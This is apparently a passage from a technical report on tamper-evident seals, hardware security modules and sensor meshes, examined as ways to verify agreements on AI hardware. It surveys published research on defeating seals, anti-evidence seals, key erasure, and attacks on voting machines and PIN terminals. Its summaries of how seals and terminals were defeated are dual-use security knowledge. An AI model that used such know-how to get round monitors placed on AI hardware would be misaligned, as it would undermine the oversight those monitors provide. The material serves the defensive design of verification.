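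Their solution is a neutron sensor with no electronics, meant to confirm that an object contains no uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the key ingredients of nuclear weapons. The sensor is a small vial of clear gel containing thousands of liquid droplets and millions of microscopic spheres, all in random positions. A neutron with enough energy can turn a droplet into a bubble about six times as wide, which permanently rearranges its surroundings. The vial is a *physical unclonable function* (PUF), an object whose random manufacturing variations give a repeatable measurement that is very hard to copy.

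An inspection would work like this:

1. The inspector shines a laser into each vial from randomly chosen positions and angles, and keeps a secret list of the light patterns that come out.
2. The host examines the vials and can choose some at random to irradiate or destroy.
3. Both sides put the object between the vials and a neutron source. Neutrons from the source have too little energy to create bubbles, but some of the neutrons from splitting uranium or plutonium atoms have enough.
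4. They remove the vials and shuffle them, so that the host can't use dummies for the measurement and then present the genuine vials for the laser test.
5. The inspector picks some laser positions from the secret list, and the host reports the light patterns they produce. If these match the originals, the vials are genuine and no high-energy neutrons have changed them.

The host can supply the laser and camera, because it doesn't know in advance which positions the inspector will choose. Moving the laser by about 0.025 mm gives an unrelated pattern. Philippe and d'Errico estimate that each vial has about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ distinct combinations of position and angle, so recording them all at one per nanosecond would take about a year. The host's design secrets are also safe, because objects with different shapes and compositions can produce the same number of bubbles.

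Their experiments confirmed that both neutrons and small movements of the laser changed the light patterns. They did not test a full inspection of a weapon. The scheme also assumes that the vials stay in the inspectors' custody until they reach the site, so it only partly solves the custody problem. Philippe and another group later demonstrated, in a mock setting, a similar challenge-and-response method that uses radio waves instead of light to monitor a whole weapons store.

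Like a weapons host, AI developers would worry that a sealed monitor attached to their servers might copy sensitive information, in their case model weights or customers' data. They couldn't look inside it without undermining the inspector's trust. A passive sensor can avoid this conflict because it checks one simple physical fact. A device that checks what a processor is computing would almost certainly need its own electronics, so both sides would also have to trust the chips inside it.

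## How seals have been defeated

Much of the public evidence on how well seals work comes from the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos, which Roger Johnston led from 1992. The team began with 79 passive seals and learned to defeat all of them with quick, low-tech methods, according to *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*. It had studied 198 seals by 2002 (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002, *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*), and by 2006 it had studied 244 designs in detail.

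### The study of 244 designs

The designs ranged from simple mechanical seals to high-tech electronic ones, and the most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that the team developed 393 successful attacks, at least one for each design. The team counted an attack as successful if the inspection procedure that the seal's users actually followed reliably failed to detect it. If a seal had no known users, the team followed the manufacturer's recommended procedure or, if there was none, devised one it considered typical.

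| Fastest attack on each design | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the container | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | $0.62 | $0.09 |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The attack times are for one well-practiced person working alone with low-tech methods. They exclude preparation done away from the container, and becoming proficient at an attack often took much longer than devising it.

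Expensive seals took only slightly longer to defeat than cheap ones. In *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, a talk in Moscow, Johnston (2006) reported a correlation of 0.10 between price and attack time, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Price therefore accounted for about 1% of the variation in attack time, and each extra dollar added an average of 0.3 seconds. The correlation between sophistication and attack time was also weak, at 0.19, partly because electronic seals have more parts to attack.

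About 19% of the designs had a role in nuclear safeguards. In *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (American Scientist, 2006), Johnston counts 46 such designs and says that the team had not yet seen any seal, nuclear ones included, that took a sophisticated attack to defeat. The 46 may include seals that countries use to guard their own material, so this isn't a count of IAEA seals.

The evidence that the attacks worked varies in strength. The team confirmed only 7% of them in rigorous blind or double-blind tests with the seal's real users or inspectors. For another 7%, inspectors examined attacked seals less formally and couldn't detect the attack. Users accepted that a further 22% worked after a demonstration, and 30% after a briefing. For the remaining 34%, the team had nobody to test against and relied on its own experience.

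Johnston and Garcia explain in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that blind tests were rare partly because sponsors seldom wanted to pay for them. The tests that were done may have made seals look better than they are, since managers often sent their best inspectors, who knew to expect an attack. The finding that most seals are easy to defeat is therefore more reliable than the exact times taken to defeat them.

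### Ten classes of weakness

Most of the 105 types of attack that Johnston's team identified fall into ten classes. Each class exploits a different assumption behind the use of a seal.

| Class | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|
| Picking | Nobody can open the seal without damaging it |
| Unsealing | Nobody can repair or hide the damage |
| Counterfeiting | Nobody outside the factory can make a convincing copy |
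| Replicating | Nobody can get a duplicate from the factory |
| Backdoors | The seal had no planted defect when the user applied it |
| Electronic attacks | An electronic seal's sensors, power, memory and signals work as designed |
| Reader attacks | The seal reader gives a true result |
| Data tampering | Serial numbers and inspection reports are accurate |
| Sabotaged sealing | Staff applied the right seal properly to a closed container |
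| Failure-mode attacks | Staff make no mistakes that an attacker could exploit |

Better hardware can help against picking, unsealing and counterfeiting, but not against a false inspection report or a seal that someone applied before closing the container door.

### Fooling the inspector

To defeat a seal, an attacker mostly has to fool the person who inspects it. A counterfeit, for example, often only has to look like the original at a quick glance.

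People often fail to notice tampering. At a conference on seals, Johnston's team asked 72 tamper-detection experts to pick out the food and drug packages that a student had tampered with, and they did no better than random guessing. In another experiment, volunteers judging forged impressions of ancient-style clay seals were wrong nearly a third of the time. The forgeries were 7.5% to 9.5% smaller than the originals on average, which a side-by-side comparison would have revealed. Most modern inspectors also lack a genuine seal for comparison. Inspectors with electronic readers often trust the reader even when the seal has obvious physical signs of tampering.

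Whether an attack succeeds also depends on how closely someone inspects the seal. Johnston and Garcia grade defeats by whether they would survive the usual inspection, an unusually careful look at the outside, a careful examination of the opened seal, or the best available forensic analysis. They gave about 15% of the 289 defeats known in 2002 the highest grade because they couldn't identify any method that would detect them. This implies that some known examination could have caught the other 85%. Opening metal cap seals in Vienna, as the IAEA does, is therefore a much harder test than the routine inspections that many of these attacks had to pass.

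The team found simple and inexpensive countermeasures for 60% of its attacks, and feasible but harder ones for another 27%. Most of these countermeasures involved changing how people install and inspect seals, for instance by training inspectors on samples of attacked seals. This is why Johnston considers the protocol for using a seal at least as important as the hardware, and thinks a modest seal used with great care can detect tampering better than a sophisticated one used poorly.

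But organizations almost never made the recommended changes. Johnston and Garcia describe security managers who were distressed by a vulnerability, relaxed when they heard it had a simple fix, and never applied the fix. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* warns that seals are particularly at risk of becoming "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without providing much security.

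Inspectors also have reasons not to look for tampering or report it. Checking seals is tedious, and reporting a suspicious one can cause an upheaval. Some inspectors claim to have checked seals they never looked at.

### Anti-evidence seals

Johnston thinks conventional seals have a basic design flaw. When someone opens one, the seal has to preserve a record of the opening, such as a scratch or a stored alarm, until an inspector arrives. In the meantime, the intruder can repair the scratch, erase the alarm or substitute a new seal.

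His alternative is an *anti-evidence* seal, which stores a secret when the user installs it and erases the secret when it detects an opening. The inspector checks that the secret is still there. An intruder has no trace to hide but would have to recreate the erased secret, because even a perfect copy of the seal would fail inspection without it.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* describes four prototypes. One, the Time Trap, contains less than $8 worth of parts and works like this:

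1. The seal picks a random key between 1 and 65,535. The user writes it down and puts the seal inside the container.
2. When a sensor detects that someone has opened the container, the seal calculates a two-letter code from the key and the current time. It permanently displays the time and the code.
3. The seal erases the key within microseconds, so nobody can use it to calculate codes for later times.
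4. An inspector who opens the container checks that the displayed time is the current time and that the code is correct for the original key.

If an intruder opens the container at noon, the seal displays noon and the code for noon. An inspector who arrives at three o'clock expects the code for three o'clock, and the intruder no longer has a key to calculate it with. There are 169 possible codes, so a guess has about a 0.6% chance of being right. A four-byte secret would reduce that chance to 1 in 4.3 billion.

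The seal also makes it harder for inspectors to fake their work. If headquarters doesn't tell them the correct code, they have to look at the seal to report it.

The same idea can improve live monitoring, where an intruder may be able to block an alarm signal. *Nuclear safeguards and security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005) proposes sending a regular "all OK" signal that changes unpredictably. If the signal stops or is wrong, the monitors know something has happened. A security module that erases its signing key after an intrusion works on a similar principle, because it can no longer produce the signature a remote verifier expects.

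Anti-evidence seals may also help when inspectors can only watch the host's staff install or remove a seal, as is common in treaty monitoring. Johnston and colleagues say that few if any seals allow for the possibility that the installer is the adversary. Staff could leave a conventional seal partly open or switch it for another. An anti-evidence seal's stored secret makes a switch much easier to detect.

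These seals still work only if the sensor detects the intrusion, the seal erases the secret before the intruder can read it, and the user keeps the other copy safe. The laboratory rated the Time Trap's security as "high" and that of conventional seals as "low", but the Time Trap's inventors made the comparison. Johnston and Garcia themselves warn that developers who assess their own products tend to find few vulnerabilities. The team devised more than 20 designs but developed only four beyond proof of principle, so the evidence for the idea is mostly theoretical.

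### Seals on New Jersey's voting machines

Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, began studying seals as an expert witness for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over New Jersey's electronic voting machines. Someone could rig a machine's count in every later election by replacing the chip that held its vote-counting program. When Appel examined the machines in 2008, he found no seal on the cover over that chip.

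Appel's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008*, published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), explains that someone could remove the cover without disturbing the seal on the vote cartridge, even though that seal appeared to hold the cover closed. Poll workers also forgot to record the seals' serial numbers about half the time, and counties reused the same numbers. An attacker could therefore get a new seal with the right number, and the records often wouldn't have revealed a wrong one.

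The state responded by adding three pieces of tape, a wire seal and a screw cap alongside the existing plastic strap for the November 2008 election, according to CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008*. Appel had read Johnston's work but had never tried to defeat a seal himself. By December, he had sent the court a video of himself removing and replacing the new seals, which took about seven minutes on his first attempt.

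The state then switched to four other kinds of seal and gave Appel samples on December 30. Four weeks later, he submitted a report on how to defeat them. During cross-examination in February 2009, the state's lawyers invited him to try his methods on a real machine. Freedom to Tinker's *NJ Voting-machine trial update* (2009), also by Appel, says that he removed all the seals, replaced the chip and restored the seals without leaving evidence of tampering. He worked slowly, in front of a judge and seven lawyers, and took 47 minutes.

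This is good evidence that a newcomer can learn to defeat several kinds of seal in a few weeks, and it came from outside the Los Alamos team. It wasn't a blind test, though, because everyone in the courtroom knew which machine Appel had opened. His journal article on the case concludes that seals are usually easy to defeat, given how people typically make and use them (abstract in Schneier, 2011, *Security Seals on Voting Machines*).

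Appel's other objection is about who inspects the seals. Election officials have custody of the machines, but the public and the losing candidates also need to know that nobody has tampered with them. In CITP's *Why seals can't secure elections* (2011), he points out that corrupt officials could hire corrupt inspectors or deliberately fail to train honest ones. He thinks witnesses from the political parties would need training on the specific seals in use, and knew of nowhere that had tried this. In the 1890s, party representatives didn't need a seal because they watched the ballot box all day. An AI agreement between several states would have a similar problem, since each state would want assurance that the inspectors were honest and competent.

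A seal also protects only the route it covers. In a later case about Georgia's voting equipment, officials cited locks and seals among their safeguards. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that an attacker could gain full control of a voting machine's software without opening the machine or removing a seal. Someone could also change an AI server's software over a network without breaking a seal.

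### Newer seals, and thousands of them

The Los Alamos figures are two decades old, and the IAEA has since introduced new seals. Its field-verifiable seal addresses one of Johnston's main complaints, because inspectors compare it with photographs of the original. But he also warned that seals with complex random patterns, such as the Cobra, are often easier to counterfeit or move than people assume, and that the devices that read them tend to be fairly easy to fool.

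There is little public evidence on whether the new seals are harder to defeat. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (Brockman, Johnston and colleagues, 2010) describes the VOID-3, an adhesive label that specialists developed for the IAEA with vulnerability assessors involved early in the design. Involving assessors early is sensible because flaws are cheaper to fix before production, but it doesn't show how well the finished label would withstand an independent team with hundreds of samples to practice on.

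Johnston's attack times also don't measure how hard it would be to defeat seals across a whole data center. Labor wouldn't be much of an obstacle. At the mean time of 1.4 minutes per seal, attacking 100,000 identical seals would take about 2,300 hours, or six working weeks for ten people. At the mean cost of 62 cents per additional seal, the materials would cost $62,000.

The risk of being detected is a bigger obstacle. Los Alamos mostly tested seals in isolation, but facilities usually combine them with guards, cameras and other protections. Suppose a camera with a clear view takes a picture every five minutes, and an attacker who needs 43 seconds per seal can't predict when the pictures will be taken. The camera has only about a 14% chance of photographing any single attack, but a 95% chance of photographing at least one of 20 separate attacks. The pictures help only if someone recognizes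 the attack in them and the host can't alter the recording.

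## Sensor meshes and key erasure in hardware security modules

Someone has to examine a seal to detect tampering, but a hardware security module checks itself, as Götte and Scheuermann point out in *Can't Touch This* (2022). The module therefore needs a sensor, a circuit to read it, and power for both. The two technologies overlap in the IAEA's electronic optical seal, which protects its electronics with the same kind of mesh that commercial modules use.

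The module also has to act on what it senses. Götte and Scheuermann cite a 1973 lecture by David Boak, of the US National Security Agency, who thought that even the best safes could hold off an expert using brute force for only several minutes. Steel hasn't become much harder since, so designers assume that a well-equipped attacker with enough time will get in, and they try to make the module erase its keys before that happens.

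### One alarm from start to finish

IBM's 4769 is a plug-in card with a Level 4 certificate, the highest FIPS grade. Vendors publish a security policy for each certified module, and in the 4769's, IBM (2021) describes how the card responds to an intrusion. If someone drilled into it, this would happen:

1. The drill goes through the metal case and reaches the mesh, where it cuts a trace or presses two traces together.
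2. The monitoring circuit detects the open circuit or short circuit.
3. The circuit clears a dedicated memory chip that holds the module's most valuable secrets, which takes less than a millisecond. It also clears other memory in the module.
4. The card's startup software can't finish without those secrets, so the card never works again. An administrator sees that it fails to start and can compare the type of alarm with other logs.

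A drill advancing at 1 mm per second moves a thousandth of a millimeter in a millisecond, so the erasure finishes long before the drill reaches a circuit. A bullet traveling at 300 m/s covers 30 cm in the same time. Götte and Scheuermann therefore say that the erasing circuit must be tough enough to finish erasing during a violent attack, or the parts holding the secrets must reliably break first.

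The sequence depends on the drill cutting through a trace. Suppose a mesh has one layer of parallel traces of width *w*, with gaps of width *g* between them. In the worst case, the hole leaves a sliver of one trace intact, so it must span the rest of that trace, the gap and the whole of the next trace to cut one completely. The smallest hole that always cuts a trace therefore has a diameter of 2*w* + *g*. This is 0.3 mm if the traces and gaps are 0.1 mm wide, and 1.5 mm if they are 0.5 mm wide.

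Many real meshes are coarse. Götte surveyed about 30 devices for a 2026 talk, *Tamper-Sensing Meshes in the Wild*, and found that most had meshes made with ordinary circuit-board processes, with features of 0.5 mm or larger. A mesh is harder to bypass if a second layer of traces covers the gaps, or if the monitoring circuit can detect damage short of a complete cut.

### Measuring resistance and capacitance

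The simplest monitoring circuit passes a small current through the mesh and measures its resistance. A cut trace stops the current, and a short circuit lets it bypass part of the mesh. Both faults change the resistance enough for a cheap circuit that uses very little power to detect them easily.

A short circuit across a small patch is harder to detect. Götte and Scheuermann give the example of a 100 mm by 100 mm mesh in which someone has bypassed a 5 mm by 5 mm patch. The patch contains about 0.25% of the trace, so the resistance falls by about 0.25%. Detecting that requires a measurement with at least 9 bits of precision, enough to distinguish 512 levels. The mesh must also be very stable. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so warming the mesh by less than one degree could hide the change if the monitor doesn't correct for temperature.

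Another method is to measure capacitance, the amount of charge that two conductors store at a given voltage. It depends on the conductors' size, their spacing and the material between them, so it changes when someone removes metal or brings another conductor close. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes an 18.5 cm by 9 cm envelope with two layers of 16 copper electrodes. The electrodes are 0.1 mm wide and 0.1 mm apart. The circuit compares each of the 8 pairs of electrodes in one layer with each of the 16 electrodes in the other, which gives 128 readings. A 0.3 mm drill destroys two electrodes and so changes several readings.

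Measuring the difference between the two electrodes in a pair cancels out some variations that affect both, such as a slightly thicker layer of copper. But the differences are tiny, with a standard deviation of 30 femtofarads (30 × 10⁻¹⁵ farads) across 115 covers of a related design. The measurement noise was 1.7 femtofarads. Garb and colleagues found that they couldn't measure the envelope reliably without a copper layer to shield it from outside electric fields. Reading a whole cover took 50 milliseconds, much longer than IBM's card takes to erase its secrets.

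### Time-domain reflectometry

Time-domain reflectometry sends a sharp electrical pulse into the mesh and times the echoes. Part of the pulse bounces back wherever the trace's electrical properties change, such as at a bend, a cut or a point where something touches it. An undamaged mesh produces a characteristic pattern of echoes, and damage changes that pattern.

If a pulse travels at speed *v*, the echo from a fault at distance *d* returns after 2*d*/*v*, because the pulse has to travel there and back. The echo from a second fault, a distance Δ*d* farther along, arrives 2Δ*d*/*v* later. A monitor that can separate echoes a time *t* apart can therefore distinguish the two faults if

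Δ*d* ≥ *vt*/2

Signals on a typical circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, or 150 mm per nanosecond. In 200 picoseconds (0.2 nanoseconds), a pulse travels 30 mm, so the monitor can separate faults that are at least 15 mm apart.

The 15 mm limit applies to telling two faults apart and is measured along the trace, which winds back and forth. If the traces and gaps are each 0.5 mm wide, 15 mm of trace covers only about 15 mm² of the mesh, equal to a square with sides of about 4 mm. A single fault much smaller than 15 mm can still change the echoes measurably.

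*High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2025) describes a monitor built with less than €10 of components. Its resolution is better than 200 picoseconds, which the paper describes as a 25-fold improvement over previous work. At a resolution 25 times coarser, 5 nanoseconds, a monitor could distinguish two faults only if they were at least about 375 mm apart along the trace.

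The low price comes from repurposing mass-produced chips. Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026) explains that an ordinary microcontroller handles the timing and measurement, while a chip designed to boost HDMI video signals sharpens the pulse. The mesh can be a standard printed circuit board, so a manufacturer doesn't need a specialized process.

Götte and Scheuermann tested several types of attack, including touching a trace with an oscilloscope probe and soldering tiny connections onto the mesh. Their classifier, the software that decides whether a pattern of echoes indicates tampering, detected them all. According to Hackaday, the monitor could also tell copies of the same mesh apart by slight manufacturing differences, which would make it hard to swap in a replacement unnoticed.

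These results are impressive for such a cheap circuit, but they come from a laboratory. Götte and Scheuermann's published design files cover about 120 test specimens and describe a setup in which a separate computer collected and analyzed the measurements, saving a series about every 30 seconds. A finished module would have to collect and analyze them inside the tamper boundary, and much faster. It would also need a low false alarm rate over years of use, even though the monitor is sensitive enough to pick up changes in temperature. Hackaday considers a bypass possible, but expects it to take a great deal of skill and some custom equipment.

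Reflectometry also has uses beyond meshes. In *Time-Domain Reflectometry for Tamper Indication in Unattended Monitoring Systems for Safeguards*, Tedeschi, Smith and colleagues (2014) studied it for nuclear inspections, where a cable between a detector and a sealed cabinet is an obvious target for tampering.

### IBM's coprocessors

IBM has been selling mesh-protected cards since August 1997, when it introduced the 4758. According to IBM, the card's core hardware and software received the world's first Level 4 validation under FIPS 140-1, the original version of the standard, in November 1998. Tech Monitor reported that the card erased its sensitive data if it sensed penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage, or excessive cold or heat. IBM also made a version with weaker tamper detection, which received a Level 3 validation.

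A second generation followed in 2000. IBM (2007) says it newly let cards identify themselves to outsiders, an early form of attestation. IBM introduced the 4764 in 2003, and later the 4765, 4767, 4769 and 4770. Götte and Scheuermann think the construction of such modules hasn't changed much since the 4758.

Winetraub (2017) found in *SpaceTEE* that only 13 of 332 modules met the Level 4 requirements for physical security. Level 4 modules may be rare partly because they are difficult to make. Staat and colleagues describe IBM's manufacturing process as involving several intricate steps and intensive quality control.

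In a conventional module of this type, the manufacturer wraps a flexible foil carrying the mesh around the circuit board. This avoids the seam that a two-part case has between its lid and base. Power and data enter through flat cables that wind between layers of foil, so no straight opening leads inside. The manufacturer then embeds the foil in several millimeters of epoxy resin, a step called *potting*. The resin sticks to the mesh's fragile traces, so the mesh is hard to remove in one piece.

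Potting also traps heat. Götte and Scheuermann calculate that a 5 mm layer of thermally conductive resin over an area of 5 cm by 5 cm would have a thermal resistance of 2 °C per watt. A processor that can run 60 °C hotter than the surrounding air could then dissipate only 30 watts. With a good processor cooler, which has a resistance of 0.1 °C per watt, it could in theory dissipate 600 watts.

The module also monitors its temperature and supply voltages, and IBM (2023) gives the limits for the 4770. That module has two levels of alarm. A *soft* alarm holds the module in reset until conditions return to normal, without erasing its secrets. A *hard* alarm erases the secrets and permanently disables the module.

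| Condition | Soft alarm | Hard alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh | None | Penetration |
| Temperature | Below 0 °C or above 83 °C | Below −38 °C or above 90 °C |
| 5-volt supply | Below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V | Above 6.28 V |
| 3.3-volt supply | None | Above 4.2 V |
| Battery | None | Below 2.4 V or above 4.2 V |

A fast enough change in temperature also triggers a hard alarm. The temperature limits do not extend beyond −42 °C and 93 °C, the temperatures at which the laboratory tested the enclosure's hardness. An attacker who cooled the enclosure to make it brittle or heated it to soften it would therefore trigger the erasure before leaving the tested range.

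The 4770's policy describes a validation under the older FIPS 140-2, so a buyer who needs a current certificate should look for one under FIPS 140-3.

### Erasing one key to lose them all

A module can hold many keys, along with software and settings, and much of this is in flash memory. Flash keeps its contents without power but takes much longer to erase than the fast memory in IBM's cards, and it can still hold old copies of data after the software has replaced them. A module that had to erase everything while a drill was coming through the wall might run out of time.

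The solution is to encrypt the stored secrets and erase only the key that decrypts them, the *key-encrypting key*. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes. Once the key is erased, an attacker can copy the entire flash chip but would have to guess among 2²⁵⁶ possible keys to decrypt the secrets.

IBM's 4770 signs statements about its identity with a private device key and stores an encrypted copy of that key in flash. The key-encrypting key is in a battery-backed memory chip built for fast erasure. A hard alarm erases that key, which leaves the encrypted device key in flash but unusable. The module doesn't allow anyone to import or export the device key, so the owner can't restore it from a backup, and the module permanently loses its ability to prove that it is genuine and intact.

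Customers can back up their keys. The 4770 stores most of these keys on its host server, encrypted under a wrapping key inside the module. Authorized administrators can export the wrapping key in encrypted form, and the module can split a key into parts so that no single person holds all of it. A bank can therefore load its wrapping key into a new card and keep using its stored keys. If the owner of a governed accelerator had a backup, they could tamper with the hardware and then restore the key, which would defeat the purpose of erasing it. Designers of such systems have to decide which keys should be recoverable, and by whom.

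A module must erase both the key-encrypting key and every secret it has already decrypted. A processor needs the unencrypted key to sign or decrypt something, so working copies pass through its ordinary memory. The 4770 also clears that memory and the buffers that carry data between its parts.

### Remanence, cold and imprinting

Cutting the power doesn't reliably erase memory. The fast-erase chips in IBM's modules are battery-backed static memory, which stores each bit in a loop of transistors with two stable states. When the power goes off, the charge in the loop takes time to leak away. Until then, some or all of the data can survive, an effect known as *data remanence*.

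Cold slows the leakage, so an attacker who chilled the memory before cutting its power might have time to connect it to other equipment and recover the key. Unusual cold is therefore a reason to erase keys even if nobody has touched the mesh. The erasure also has to be active. In the 4770, the tamper controller overwrites the key storage with zeros or random values while it still has power. Götte and Scheuermann say the 4758 had both radiation and temperature sensors to protect its memory.

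*Imprinting* is a slower effect. If a memory cell holds the same bit for years, its transistors age unevenly, which can affect the state the cell tends to take when it powers up. Someone who examined the cells after an erasure might be able to infer some of the bits they used to hold, because overwriting the key at the last moment doesn't reverse the aging.

Designers can reduce imprinting by regularly inverting the stored bits, so that each cell spends about half its time in each state, or by moving the key around the memory. They can also replace the key periodically and re-encrypt the stored secrets under the new one. Key-encrypting keys are particularly prone to imprinting because a module may otherwise keep the same one for its whole life, but they are small, so these precautions add little overhead.

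### Sensitivity and false alarms

A more sensitive monitor catches subtler attacks but is more likely to react to harmless changes. The module has to distinguish attacks from harmless changes within moments, and it can't reverse an erasure.

Suppose a monitor reads its mesh ten times a second, or about 315 million times a year. If random noise pushes one reading in a million over the limit, the module will erase its keys by mistake almost once a day. Requiring three bad readings in a row would practically eliminate these errors, provided the noise in each reading is independent. Götte and Scheuermann's reflectometry system similarly erases keys only if enough further measurements confirm the change. In this example, waiting for two more readings gives an attacker an extra 0.2 seconds, hundreds of times longer than the erasure itself takes.

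A warm module gives the same shifted reading every time, so repeating the measurement doesn't correct for temperature. Garb and colleagues measured their capacitive covers at temperatures from −20 °C to 60 °C. Even after they corrected for shifts shared by whole groups of electrodes, some readings at 60 °C differed from those at 20 °C by as much as 1,500 units. A fixed limit loose enough to allow for these shifts would miss any attack that moved a reading by less than 1,500 units, which is nearly 12 times the random noise's standard deviation of 129 units.

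A monitor could measure the temperature and adjust its limits, although that gives attackers another sensor to interfere with. IBM's two levels of alarm are another partial solution. Moderate heat only stops the module from working, so a broken air conditioner doesn't erase the keys. A break in the mesh erases them immediately, but breaks rarely happen by accident.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how many modules the owner has. If each module erased its keys by mistake once a century on average, a bank with ten modules would see about one false erasure a decade. An operator with 100,000 would see about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. Petrie and Aarne therefore list infrequent false positives among the requirements for protected AI accelerators.

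### Batteries, and covers that don't reopen

A mesh offers no protection while its monitoring circuit is off. An attacker could disconnect the module's power, cut the mesh, repair it and switch the power back on. Staat and colleagues therefore argue that a monitor must treat even a temporary loss of power as tampering. The module needs a battery to keep the monitor running during power cuts, shipping and storage.

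IBM's 4769 warns its administrator when the battery is low, and a dead battery triggers a hard alarm. The threshold of 2.4 volts presumably leaves enough energy for the erasure. The batteries are on a separate card, so the administrator can replace them without opening the protected module. But they have to be replaced in time, even in spares on a shelf. If batteries lasted five years, an operator with 100,000 modules would have to replace about 55 every day. Garb and colleagues also say that battery-backed designs have shorter lives and are more sensitive to their environment, which is one reason for developing battery-free covers that regenerate their key at each start.

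Security meshes also make hardware failures more expensive. Staat and colleagues point out that nobody can open a mesh and reseal it. If a memory chip fails inside a potted module, the owner has to throw away the whole module. A bank can accept this because it keeps copies of its keys in several modules and the failed card is a small part of its computing equipment. Throwing away a server full of AI accelerators would be much more expensive.

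### A mesh that rotates

Götte and Scheuermann's inertial module uses a coarse mesh of ordinary circuit boards instead of resin and fine foil. The mesh spins around a stationary computer, so an attacker would have to stop it or follow its motion to work on it.

An accelerometer on the spinning part detects any attempt to stop it. At a distance *r* from the axis, an object rotating at angular speed ω experiences an acceleration of

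*a* = ω²*r*

At 1,000 revolutions per minute and a radius of 10 cm, the centripetal acceleration is about 1,100 m/s², or more than 100 times gravity. Halving the speed cuts the acceleration to a quarter, a drop that even a cheap sensor can detect. Vibration should rarely cause false alarms, because the ground acceleration in the 2011 Tohoku earthquake was about 0.3 times gravity.

A person couldn't survive the acceleration of rotating with the mesh, so an attacker would need a machine. To keep a tool within a 5 mm patch of the mesh for ten seconds, the machine would have to match the module's speed to about 0.005%, and the tool would have to do delicate work under the same acceleration. Götte and Scheuermann consider this infeasible. The main weak point is the shaft, where the mesh moves slowly and has an opening. They suggest protecting the shaft with a second rotating mesh.

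The mesh only has to sweep over every part of the computer once per revolution, so it can have gaps that let air through. The computer can then use an ordinary cooler, which Götte and Scheuermann expect to allow 10 to 100 times the computing power of a conventional module.

Their prototype had room for one or two Raspberry Pi computers, which are about the size of a credit card. It spun at more than 1,000 revolutions per minute when they clamped it to a workbench, although it vibrated. Its power supply and data link worked at high speed, and the accelerometer's readings closely matched the formula after calibration. The tests show that the mechanism works, but they didn't include attacks on the spinning mesh, and Götte and Scheuermann say its design still needs work.

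The motor also needs continuous power, and the bearings wear out. The motor draws an estimated 10 watts, so a large laptop battery would run it for about ten hours, and a 48-hour delivery would take about five such batteries.

Technicians can stop the module to replace a worn bearing or failed memory, then start it again. The mesh doesn't protect the computer during the repair, so Götte and Scheuermann propose giving a trusted technician a cryptographic token that allows a particular module to stop during a set period. Independent witnesses could watch the work, though rival states would probably find it hard to agree on who they should be.

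## How payment terminals and security modules have been defeated

In the best-documented attacks on payment terminals and security modules, the tamper sensors mostly worked as designed. The attackers reached the secrets by a route the sensors didn't cover, such as an exposed wire or the module's own commands.

### Two certified PIN terminals

A PIN terminal is the keypad device that a shop's customers use to pay by card. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two of the most widely used models in Britain, which they bought online for less than $20 each. Both had passed Visa's security evaluation, and both had sensors or resin around their most sensitive parts.

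| Part or attack | Ingenico i3300 | Dione Xtreme |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | Switch, plus four contacts under the keypad panel | One contact |
| Drilling from behind | Mesh across a whole layer of the circuit board | No sensor |
| Main processor | In resin, inside a coarse mesh | In resin, together with the keypad |
| Data line to the customer's card | Unencrypted and within reach | Unencrypted and within reach |

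These measures protected the banks' and merchants' cryptographic keys fairly well. But the customer's card details and PIN passed along the line between the terminal and the chip on the card, and an attacker could tap that line without setting off a sensor. The Ingenico's mesh would have detected drilling through the circuit board, but the board already had holes that an attacker could use. With the card details and PIN, the attacker could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash in countries that hadn't adopted chip cards.

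A terminal could pass Visa's evaluation only if defeating its tamper detection cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or if planting a PIN-stealing bug cost more than $25,000, took more than ten hours or was detectable. Drimer and colleagues found that neither terminal met any of these conditions. A bent paperclip was enough to tap one terminal and a needle the other, and attaching them took minutes with some practice. In *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* (2008), they put the cost of the recording equipment at a couple of hundred pounds, which was then about $400, or less than 2% of the $25,000 threshold.

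The researchers repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for a BBC program, with the owner's consent, and obtained a journalist's card details and PIN. *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (2009), by the same researchers, describes a criminal operation that hid tiny mobile-phone modules inside terminals during or soon after manufacture, before the terminals reached shops.

### What the boundary has to contain

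Drimer and colleagues blame the design process more than any single component. An industry insider told them that the parts of a similar product met or exceeded best practice, but that nobody had told the designers how their parts fitted into the overall security. The documentation didn't help much, with 2,852 pages of core specifications and test documents for chip card payments and another 810 pages from Visa.

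They propose a much shorter document, a few pages long, that traces each secret through the system and states what every boundary it crosses must guarantee. Tracing the PIN through the terminals immediately shows that it leaves the protected area unencrypted, so the designer has to either enclose the line to the card or encrypt the PIN.

Enclosing the line is difficult because customers have to put their own cards in the slot. Drimer and colleagues suggested that a thin circuit hidden in the slot could intercept the data without disturbing any sensor, although they hadn't built one. They doubted that any compact, cheap terminal could prevent this. Encryption was available, but British banks had issued cards that didn't support it, saving perhaps $1 per card across 70 million accounts.

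Encryption also fails if an attacker can turn it off. On eight of the 15 cards the researchers checked, the list of options the card supported had no signature, so an attacker could alter it and make the terminal send the PIN unencrypted.

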